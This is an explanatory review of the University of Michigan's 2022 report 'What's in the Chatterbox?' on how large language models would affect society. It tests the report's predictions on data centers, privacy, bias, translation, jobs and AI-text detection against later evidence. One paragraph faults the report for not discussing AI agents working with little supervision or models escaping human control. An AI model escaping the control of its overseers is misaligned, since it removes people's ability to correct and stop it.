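# "What's in the Chatterbox?": the University of Michigan's 2022 report on large language models

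## The report and its method of prediction by analogy

*What's in the Chatterbox?* (2022), by Johanna Okerlund, Evan Klasky and colleagues, is a 134-page report on how large language models were likely to change society. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The Technology Assessment Project, part of the Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP) at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, published the report on April 27, 2022. This was seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when, according to the report, most people knew nothing about the technology. The report examines the history of highways, typewriters, lung-function meters and dozens of other technologies, and argues that language models would follow similar paths.

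Seven people wrote the report. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, directs STPP, and Molly Kleinman manages it. Okerlund was a postdoctoral researcher in human-computer interaction. Klasky was finishing a master's degree in environmental justice. Aditya Middha and Sujin Kim were undergraduates in computer science and political science. Hannah Rosenfeld, a policy graduate with seven years in the technology industry, had co-written the project's 2020 report on facial recognition in schools.

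The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private grant-maker that supports scientific research, provided at least part of the funding. The program announced the grant in June 2021 in the University of Michigan's *STPP wins grant to explore Large Language Models* (2021), which promised an open-access report and a separate research paper on the method. The foundation describes the purpose as "actionable recommendations" for developing and governing the models. The report came out ten months after the announcement, with a press notice, the University of Michigan's *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022). A revised version has a May date in its file name, but its pages are still dated April 2022.

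### The models the authors knew

To build a language model, developers first gather a corpus, the texts they will train it on. The corpus for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that "What's in the Chatterbox?" discusses most, was 570 gigabytes, roughly equivalent to 570,000 books of 400 pages each. It combined web pages, digitized books and Wikipedia, and OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight because it trusted that text more.

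In training, software cuts the corpus into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that store the patterns, so that the model predicts text better. By then, most developers used the transformer, a 2017 design that lets a model relate any two words in a sentence, not only close neighbors. After training, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples to change its behavior. OpenAI needed only 80 hand-written examples to sharply change how GPT-3 answered questions about violence or injustice.

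A user types in some text, and the finished model continues it. GPT-3 could write a news article from a headline, and people who tried to tell such articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A few examples in the prompt were enough to set it a new task, so a single model could translate, summarize and write computer code without separate training for each.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Okerlund and colleagues cite an outside estimate that training it could have cost $4.6 million, or taken 355 years on a single graphics chip. OpenAI found errors in the training data partway through but continued, because starting again would have cost too much. Nobody outside OpenAI could download the model. App developers, who build products on another organization's model, had to apply to OpenAI for paid access. Free alternatives existed, such as GPT-J from the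 volunteer group EleutherAI, but GPT-J was weaker and the group relied on donated computing power.

"What's in the Chatterbox?" has some minor errors in its table of influential models and in the surrounding text. The table below compares the report's figures with those the developers published.

| Model | Developer | In the report | From the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2017, 340 million parameters | 2018, 340 million |
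| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2.7 billion | 2019, 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020, 175 billion | the same |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 2020, 6.7 billion | 2021, 6 billion |
| WuDao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 2021, 1.75 trillion | the same |

The transformer dates from 2017, and the report's reference list dates the BERT paper to 2018. The sizes 2.7 and 6.7 billion match two smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained for comparison, which may explain the mix-up. Google's Switch Transformer passed a trillion parameters a few months before WuDao 2.0, which the table lists as the first model to do so. None of the predictions depends on these details, but the GPT-2 error reduces the increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 from about 117-fold to 65-fold, in a passage about how much size matters.

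### Reasoning from older technologies

"What's in the Chatterbox?" uses a method called the analogical case study. The method assumes that technologies develop and spread in recurring social patterns, a claim from science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies shape technologies and live with them. If the claim is right, the history of an old technology offers clues about a new one. Parthasarathy had used the approach since 2019, and STPP had already applied it to facial recognition and vaccine hesitancy. When the University of Michigan announced the grant, Kleinman argued that past cases can help with inventions that people call too new to regulate, because in Kleinman's experience even the newest inventions raise "many of the same social and ethical questions as older generations of technology".

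The team began work in May 2021 with training in the history and sociology of technology. They then read the literature on the effects of language models, which was small and came nearly all from journalists and from researchers who worked on language software. They also read two short stories by the science fiction writer N. K. Jemisin to stimulate their creativity.

Next they brainstormed two types of cases. Type 1 cases resemble language models in function, because they process large amounts of data, often to predict something. One example is biobanks, the large stores of DNA and health data that researchers use to study disease. Type 2 cases have effects that people already expected from language models, such as racial bias or heavy energy use. The spirometer, a device that measures lung function, is one example, because its software applies a lower standard of "normal" to Black patients.

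Team members researched the cases, presented them to one another and discussed what they implied for language models. Then they drew up a new list of cases and went round again. They stopped when they were confident that they had exhausted the implications they could anticipate. Okerlund and colleagues sorted the results under six headings, three about building the models and three about using them, and added a case study of one profession:

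1. worse environmental injustice
2. a faster-growing thirst for data
3. quick absorption into existing institutions
4. deeper inequality
5. changes in work and expertise
6. a more fragmented society
7. the case study: scientific research

### The traffic light

The chapter on work uses the history of traffic lights as an analogy for how language models will affect jobs. Police officers once stood at intersections and directed vehicles by hand. When timed lights took over the task, responsibility for it passed to engineers and electricians. The police resisted at first, but they kept their jobs and moved to dealing with people who broke traffic laws. Okerlund and colleagues infer that language models will also change most occupations without abolishing them. They expect the models to take over routine tasks, leaving people with work that is harder and often riskier.

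The analogy between traffic lights and language models could fail in several ways. Police officers who no longer had to direct traffic still had many other duties, but a translator or copywriter may have no other duty to fall back on. The number of cars was also growing quickly in those years, and more cars meant more violations with or without traffic lights, so the growth in cars may explain the new police work better than the lights do. Language models also keep changing, unlike traffic lights. "What's in the Chatterbox?" notes that each generation brings new abilities, so a model may be able to do next year the task that a worker moves to this year.

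The prediction is also easy to satisfy, because an occupation that lost half its workers would still be "changed, not abolished."

The report's next case points the other way. In the 19th century the telegraph let buyers and sellers deal with each other directly, which removed the need for many wholesalers and other middlemen. False rumors sent by wire then set off financial panics, and companies created a new trade in checking commercial information. "What's in the Chatterbox?" concludes that language models will likewise eliminate some kinds of work and create others. Both conclusions may well be right, but predicting what will happen to a particular job requires knowing whether it is more like the police officer's or the wholesaler's. The report gives only a rough guide, that losses will fall mostly on work tightly coupled to earlier technologies, such as moderating social media. The wholesalers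 don't obviously fit that description.

### Earlier surveys, and a gap

By April 2022 several groups had listed the dangers of language models. The best-known paper was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They used "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model that strings together likely words without understanding what they mean. They warned about the energy that training consumes, about corpora too large for anyone to inspect, and about the prejudice that models absorb from them. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru said Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to make major revisions to the paper, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Google fired Mitchell a few months later, and the dispute led newspapers around the world to write about language models.

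Two broader surveys followed in 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, most of them at Stanford, covered topics from robotics to law. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Laura Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six groups, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and harm to jobs and the environment.

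Most of the Michigan report's headings therefore already had some counterpart in print. Okerlund and colleagues added the history, and with it an account of how companies, officials and ordinary people would behave once the models arrived. Bender and colleagues had worried about carbon emissions, while the Michigan team asked whose neighborhood would get the data center and whether residents could safely protest. The team also wrote for lawmakers and proposed a long list of rules. Their report cites the Stanford survey mainly for the benefits that enthusiasts hoped for, and it does not cite Weidinger and colleagues.

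The report's biggest gap is autonomy. It predicts four uses for language models: generating text, summarizing it, translating it and holding a conversation. In each, the model responds to a person. The report does not discuss models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, or models that escape human control. Neither idea was obscure. In December 2021 OpenAI had shown a version of GPT-3 that searched the web for its answers, and the Stanford survey has a section on AI safety and alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's behavior in line with what people intend. One of the two Jemisin stories, "The Trojan Girl", is about rogue programs living on a future internet.

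The team may have left loss of control off its list of expected effects partly because it predicted by analogy with older technologies, such as the spirometer, which don't make plans. But people have lost control of technology before. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a computer worm that spread much faster than he had intended and crippled thousands of machines. If the team had listed loss of control, it could have found Type 2 cases for it.

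### How far the method can be trusted

The weakest step is the choice of cases. The team found them by brainstorming and picked Type 2 cases because they already displayed the effect in question. A racially biased spirometer can show how bias gets into a device and why it stays there for decades, but not how often this happens, because the team didn't draw it from a pool of biased and unbiased devices. Political scientists call this error selecting on the dependent variable. Barbara Geddes showed in a 1990 article that apparent lessons from cases chosen this way can disappear once a researcher adds cases where the outcome never occurred.

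Okerlund and colleagues describe no search for technologies that resembled language models but did not have the feared effect. To their credit, they include history that supports opposing conclusions. One chapter presents the cochlear implant, a surgical hearing device, as a gain in privacy for deaf people, who can manage without an interpreter, while another presents it as a threat to deaf schools and organizations. This also suggests how much the results depend on what the team looked for. The rule of stopping when no new implications emerged has the same problem, because it shows when seven people and their helpers ran out of ideas, not whether they had found every implication.

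"What's in the Chatterbox?" gives no probabilities or deadlines for its predictions, so a reader can't tell whether an outcome was considered 60% or 95% likely, or whether it was expected by 2025 or 2050. The body of the text mostly uses "we expect" or "likely", but the key points at the head of each chapter often drop the hedge. For example, one key point is that data centers "will be classified" as critical infrastructure, meaning facilities with special legal protection.

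Scholars of anticipatory governance, the tradition in which the report places itself, would answer that this criticism misunderstands its purpose. They start from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to steer while it is young, but nobody knows its effects then, and by the time they are clear it is hard to change. These scholars therefore try to prepare for a range of possible futures while there is still time, rather than rely on one forecast. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, whose 2013 framework for responsible innovation the report cites, separate anticipation from prediction for this reason and urge researchers to ask "what if" questions. David Guston, whom the report also cites, has described anticipation as practicing a capacity to respond, more than foreseeing what will happen. On this view, a warning about data centers was worth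 making if it led one town council to ask about its water supply, even if a shortage was unlikely.

The method can fairly be defended as a way to prepare for possible futures rather than to forecast them. That defense fits the question about language models that Parthasarathy raised when the University of Michigan announced the grant, which was how to "maximize their societal benefits while minimizing their harm". It fits the finished report less well. "What's in the Chatterbox?" defines the analogical case study in its glossary as a way of "predicting the impact of emerging technologies", and on most topics it describes one future, where a scenario planner would sketch several. Preparation also requires rough odds, because a regulator with a small budget has to choose which futures to prepare for. Since the report gives no probabilities, readers can now check whether events moved in the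 direction it predicted and for the reasons it gave, but not whether it was as confident as it should have been.

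## Data centers, training data and bias

Okerlund and colleagues begin their predictions with data centers, the warehouses full of computers that train and run language models. They compare data center construction to the US highway program, which displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s. City planners used federal money to clear districts they called blighted, which tended to be Black and immigrant neighborhoods that had gone decades without investment. The team infers that developers looking for cheap land will again drive out poor residents. The University of Michigan's one-page summary, *LLM Implications*, instead describes construction as "already disproportionately harming marginalized populations".

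### Displacement and pollution

Data centers have displaced far fewer people than the highways did, probably because their developers acquire land differently. Highway planners could use eminent domain, the government's power to force a sale, and a road into a city center has to cross whatever is in its path. A data center company usually needs a willing seller and can choose an empty field. In Prince William County, Virginia, landowners along a rural road asked the county to rezone their land so they could sell it to data center developers. Neighboring Loudoun County has the world's largest cluster of data centers and is one of the richest counties in the United States.

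The prediction about pollution has held up better. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues used models, not medical records, to estimate that air pollution from US data centers and the power plants that supply them could cause more than $20 billion a year in health costs by 2030. Poorer communities bore more of the estimated costs, and the cost per household could be 200 times as high in some places as in others. The estimates suggest that a map of who lives beside data centers would miss many of the people affected, because the power plants may be far away.

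xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, powers its Colossus 2 data center in the Memphis, Tennessee, area with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, describes a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that xAI installed the turbines without air permits between August and December 2025. By April 2026 there were at least 27. The NAACP estimates that they could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives a figure of more than 5,000 tons, from one of the groups representing the NAACP. Both figures come from the plaintiffs' side and are estimates of potential emissions rather than measurements.

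Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permits, because each was on a trailer and would stay less than a year. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge rejected the claim that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case go ahead, though xAI's liability is still undecided. Residents have also brought a proposed class action over noise, and xAI and SpaceX want the court to narrow the suit, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

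Okerlund and colleagues expected data centers' pollution to come from backup diesel generators. They did not foresee that companies unable to connect to the grid fast enough would build their own gas power plants.

### Water and electricity

The report's main water figure is 360,000 gallons a day for one medium-sized data center. The report compares this daily figure with the 5 billion gallons that Ann Arbor, Michigan, uses in a year. The data center uses about 131 million gallons a year, or 2.6% of the city's total. The executive summary leaves out that the figure is for a single center, so a reader could take it for the whole industry's use.

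Data centers can use a much larger share of the water in a small town. The report describes The Dalles, Oregon, where Google refused to disclose its water use, calling it a trade secret. The city released the figures in December 2022 after a legal fight with a newspaper. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the town's water. Residents had reason to worry about the water use and to object to the secrecy.

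Estimates of the water used per chatbot answer have fallen sharply. In 2025 Ben Green, a professor at the school that published the report, told an audience that a 100-word email from ChatGPT uses about a bottle of fresh water, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Green discusses local impacts of data centers*. Deseret News (2026) cites newer estimates of 1 to 10 milliliters per prompt, about 99% lower. Ren, who had worked on the older estimate, told the newspaper that a two-year-old figure can't describe today's systems.

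Data centers' total electricity use is still rising quickly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that they used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while use by AI-focused centers grew 50%. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expected the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. By November 2026, its projection was roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people now also use AI for video and long agent tasks, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

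The report predicts higher utility prices for people who live nearby. Its example is Quincy, Washington, where Microsoft and Yahoo used more than four times as much power as all the homes and small businesses combined. Evidence since then points both ways:

- **Prices rose with data center demand.** PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. Customers pay that cost through their bills.
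- **Prices rose less where demand grew.** Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states with faster-growing demand since 2019 had tended to see smaller price increases, because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales.

These findings are compatible. As the IEA explains, new demand can lower prices where there is spare capacity and raise them where supply is tight. PJM's supply was tight. The prediction is therefore right for some regions, but the report does not identify them.

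### Protest

More than a dozen US states have passed laws that raise the penalties for protests at pipelines and other "critical infrastructure". In 2018, officers in Louisiana used one of these laws to arrest three people who were watching pipeline construction from a canoe and a kayak. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Okerlund and colleagues predict that the US government will also classify data centers as critical infrastructure, and that protesting against them will become a crime.

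The first half of the prediction was likely to come true. Federal officials had already listed data center operators among "essential critical infrastructure workers" in March 2020, and Britain designated data centers as critical infrastructure in 2024. But the label does not make protest illegal, and the Louisiana arrests depended on a state law with special penalties for trespassing.

Opponents of data centers have mostly fought at council meetings and in court, and they have often won. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of US projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that sum was for delayed projects, and a project can be late for several reasons. *EJAI* (2026), a study of a mapping tool for residents, notes that county boards decide many of these disputes, and it cites moratoria in Orange and Durham counties. The main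 weakness of the pipeline analogy is that pipeline protesters often arrive after a state or federal agency has approved the route, while a data center usually needs permission from local politicians elected by its neighbors.

A local refusal does not always stop a project, however. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project that wanted city water, and the developer switched to a design that did not need it. The next month, the board of Saline Township, south of Ann Arbor, refused to rezone farmland for a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, and the township settled within weeks and let the project proceed. Tatjana Washington estimates that the data center will withdraw roughly 1.8 billion gallons of water a year, over a third of Ann Arbor's use. The developer says its closed cooling system will need about as much water as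 an office building.

The xAI case came closest to the predicted loss of rights. The US Justice Department claimed it could end the NAACP's lawsuit on its own authority, but the court refused on October 19, 2026, Earthjustice reported. If the department had won, residents could have sued polluters only when the government allowed it.

### Consent and what people reveal

Okerlund and colleagues argue that training data raises the same privacy problem as genetic data. A person who takes a DNA test also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to it. Police found the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, through the genetic profiles of distant relatives. Similarly, people mention family and neighbors in their posts, and a model trained on many such posts can combine scattered facts into a portrait of someone who was careful online. Individual consent can't prevent this,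 so the team points to genetics projects that also sought consent from whole communities.

The technical part of this prediction was right. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was correct about 85% of the time. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous accounts to real people. In their best result, they identified 68% of the targets, and nine out of ten matches were correct.

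The team also wrongly predicted that people would respond by sharing less. By July 2025 about 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT. That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The report should have been more cautious, given its own example of Equifax. After hackers stole the records of over 140 million people from the credit bureau in 2017, 54.2% of those surveyed thought it should stop operating as one. Most people never chose to deal with Equifax, so their opinion of it is weak evidence of what they will type into a tool that helps them immediately. The report's better evidence is that some users moved to DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search company, but far more stayed with Google.

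Website owners became less willing to share their text with AI developers. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains. They found that in a single year, owners had put more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources in one widely used corpus off limits to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles about a fifth of all websites, began blocking such crawlers by default for new customers. Many of the limits owners set are only requests, which crawlers can ignore.

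Okerlund and colleagues also correctly predicted that developers would want text and speech from marginalized communities. They praise Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that refused to hand over its recordings. Five months after the report was published, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web, including more than a thousand hours of Māori. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori people for permission.

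The team thought deaf people and immigrants might gain privacy by using a model instead of a human interpreter, although the company running the model would still receive what they said. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep users' conversations, even deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order lasted until September.

### Copyright

The report says little about copyright, which became the main legal fight over training data. Its executive summary states that developers crawl the web "judiciously to stay on the right side of copyright laws". The report also presents EleutherAI's public corpus, the Pile, as a rare example of openness. Books3, which the report lists as part of the Pile, was a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

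The early US rulings turned on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission:

| Case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, February 2025 | Not fair use | Ross copied legal summaries to build a competing search tool, which was not a language model |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | The model used the books for a very different purpose |
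| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Fair use | The authors gave too little evidence that the model hurt their sales |

The judge in the Meta case added that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances. Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

None of this resembles the community consent that the genomics cases suggested. Copyright protects the text's owner, who is often not the person it describes or even the person who wrote it. In 2024, Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year without giving the users a say.

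### The spirometer and the oximeter

The report uses two medical devices as examples of bias. One is the spirometer, which a patient blows into so that its software can compare the volume of air with the expected value for someone of the same age, height and sex. For Black patients, the software lowered that value, typically by 10 to 15% in the US. If the expected value is 4 liters for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same build, and both blow 3.2 liters, the white man is at 80% of normal and the Black man at 94%, so a doctor may treat only the white man. The adjustment goes back to slaveholders who measured the lungs of enslaved people and ignored the effects of forced labor and abuse. In 1999 an insulation manufacturer used it to demand that Black workers show worse lung damage than white workers to get compensation for asbestos disease.

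Okerlund and colleagues wrote in 2022 that diagnosis had not changed despite many publications on the bias. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the main US body for lung specialists, recommended a single standard for all races. James Diao and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the switch could raise disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion a year. But it could also disqualify some Black applicants from jobs that require healthy lungs, such as firefighting.

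The other device, the pulse oximeter, clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. It can read too high in people with dark skin. Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this by comparing oximeter readings in existing hospital records with blood tests taken within ten minutes. When oximeters at their own hospital showed a safe level, the blood test revealed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The report wrongly describes this study as "a randomized controlled trial", a strange mistake given that the study is famous and came from the same university. The mistake does not weaken the finding, because checking a device against a more accurate test does not require randomization.

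The oximeter fits the prediction of lasting bias better than the spirometer does. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test new oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. In its 2013 guidance, the agency had asked for as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. The proposal would not remove the oximeters that hospitals already own.

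The spirometer's bias was easier to fix than a language model's because it was a number in a published formula that specialists could find and delete. A language model has no single number like this to delete, so the analogy may make the report's case look weaker than it is.

### Bias in language models

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested for hidden bias in a 2024 study in *Nature*. They gave GPT-4 and several older models sentences in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the speaker. In one experiment, the models had to decide the fate of an imaginary defendant based on a statement unrelated to the crime. They convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard American English. In murder cases where the choice was life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% and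 22.8%, respectively. When the researchers asked the newer models about Black people directly, the answers were mostly favorable. Developers had trained away the open insults that worried critics in 2022, but the bias against the dialect remained. The study is good evidence for Okerlund and colleagues' warning that bias would become harder to see.

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models' medical advice on 1,000 emergency-room cases, varying only the description of the patient's background, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health checks more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they suggested mental health assessments six or seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. Some disadvantaged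 patients would have gotten too much of the wrong kind of care, whereas the spirometer analogy suggests they would get too little.

### Translation

The report predicts poor translation for nearly every language, even to and from English and Chinese. For widely spoken languages, the prediction proved wrong within about two years. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, where people compare the output of competing systems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best in most of the eleven language pairs. The organizers still titled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

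For languages with little text online, the prediction was right at first. Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 204 languages in 2023 and found that it did worse than conventional translation software in 84% of them. The gap has since narrowed. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages in 2025, it scored 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. The exam measures understanding, not translation, and doesn't cover thousands of smaller languages. Yoruba has more than 40 million speakers, so the amount of written text in a language seems to matter more than the number of speakers.

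The team also worried that cheap translation would become an excuse to cut human services, just as some deaf activists feared that cochlear implants would cost deaf schools their funding. In July 2025 the US Justice Department told federal agencies to reduce non-essential services in languages other than English and encouraged them to consider AI translation. AI made the policy easier to defend, though the policy itself came from an executive order making English the official language.

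## Work, trust in writing, and scientific research

Besides traffic police, Okerlund and colleagues cite genetic counselors and supermarket cashiers as workers whose jobs changed but survived when a new technology arrived. Counselors used to study a family's medical history and advise on the risk of inherited disease, until companies began selling cheap genetic tests directly to the public. Specialized clinics survived, but they are small and tend to see complex cases. Supermarkets kept cashiers after installing self-checkout machines, and the cashiers now help customers who are often already annoyed because an item won't scan. The team takes both examples as signs that people will end up with the harder and riskier tasks.

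Neither case fits this conclusion very well. The chapter says that genetic tests put untrained patients and doctors "in the risky position of interpreting the results", so some of the risk moved outside the profession. Cashiers still exist, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall by about a tenth in ten years, partly because of self-checkout.

### Employment

The US labor market as a whole has changed little so far. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a study by the Budget Lab at Yale, which sorted jobs by exposure to AI, the share of their tasks that ChatGPT could help with. The percentages of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs stayed about the same for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects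 on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have done worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and divided occupations into fifths by exposure. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

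Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and blamed rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But they found that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive, not causal.

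*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests the link more directly, using data on which Danish employers adopted chatbots. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, pay and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar people who didn't use them, and the data rule out an average effect above 2%. Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors. However, the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work, and some firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve.

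Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the US job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and so not count as unemployed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

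AI probably explains part of the gap for young workers, but nobody has shown how much. Okerlund and colleagues did not predict this gap. In their cases, they considered what happens to people already in an occupation, but not how newcomers will learn it once software does the simple tasks that beginners used to practice on.

Freelancers have no employer to move them to other duties, so they resemble the telegraph's wholesalers more than the traffic police. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programmers rose 24%.

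### Harder tasks

There is little evidence that AI makes the remaining work harder. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Many of these tasks involved checking AI output or fitting AI into existing routines. They change the work but don't obviously make it more dangerous or stressful.

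Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, and found that the work became more pleasant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. Cashiers had the opposite experience with self-checkout, perhaps because it took away their easy customers, while the assistant helped agents with both easy and difficult ones. If a company lets a chatbot answer first, its agents may also be left with the difficult customers.

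The report contradicts itself on content moderation, the removal of violent or abusive posts from social media. Its summary predicts that language models will "completely eliminate" this work. The chapter instead uses moderation to predict a new global workforce, in which well-paid staff in cities like San Francisco set the rules and poorly paid workers in countries like the Philippines and India read the worst material.

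The chapter's prediction was already coming true as the team wrote it. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, employed by a contractor, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter it was building. OpenAI had sent the first texts in November 2021, and the workers took home less than $2 an hour. The summary's prediction also has some support. In 2024 TikTok laid off hundreds of employees in Malaysia as it shifted moderation toward AI.

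### Resistance

Okerlund and colleagues expected workers to resist, starting with unions, and consumers to support them. The Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, a year after the report came out. About 11,500 writers stopped work for 148 days. Pay was a major issue, but the writers also wanted limits on AI. Under the contract they won, studios can't require a writer to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work, and they must tell writers when material they hand over came from AI. Writers can use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train models on old scripts. In a Gallup poll that August, 72% of Americans sympathized more with the writers and 19% with the studios.

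The prediction was correct, though the writers fought over who would control the technology rather than trying to keep it out. Their success may be hard to repeat, because they had a strong union and could stop production, while graduates who are never hired can't strike.

### AI writing and its detection

People once checked who had written a document by examining the handwriting. The typewriter made forgery easier and led to a new kind of expert, the document examiner, who could link a page to a particular machine by its spacing, alignment and type. Okerlund and colleagues imagine a similar job for AI text. They also discuss Turnitin, a program that compares students' papers with a huge database of earlier papers and reference works. Students responded with essay-writing services and advice on how to avoid detection. The report predicts the same race between AI writing and its detection,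 with companies selling tools to both sides, and says the result will be "cultures of suspicion on a massive scale".

The race began within a year. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. It withdrew the detector that July. Turnitin added a detector in April and said its rate of false accusations was below 1%. Vanderbilt University calculated that even 1% would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year, and switched the tool off. Other companies began to sell "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get past detectors, and in 2025 Turnitin began trying to detect those as well.

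Some writers were more likely than others to be falsely accused of using AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have since become much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on longer passages.

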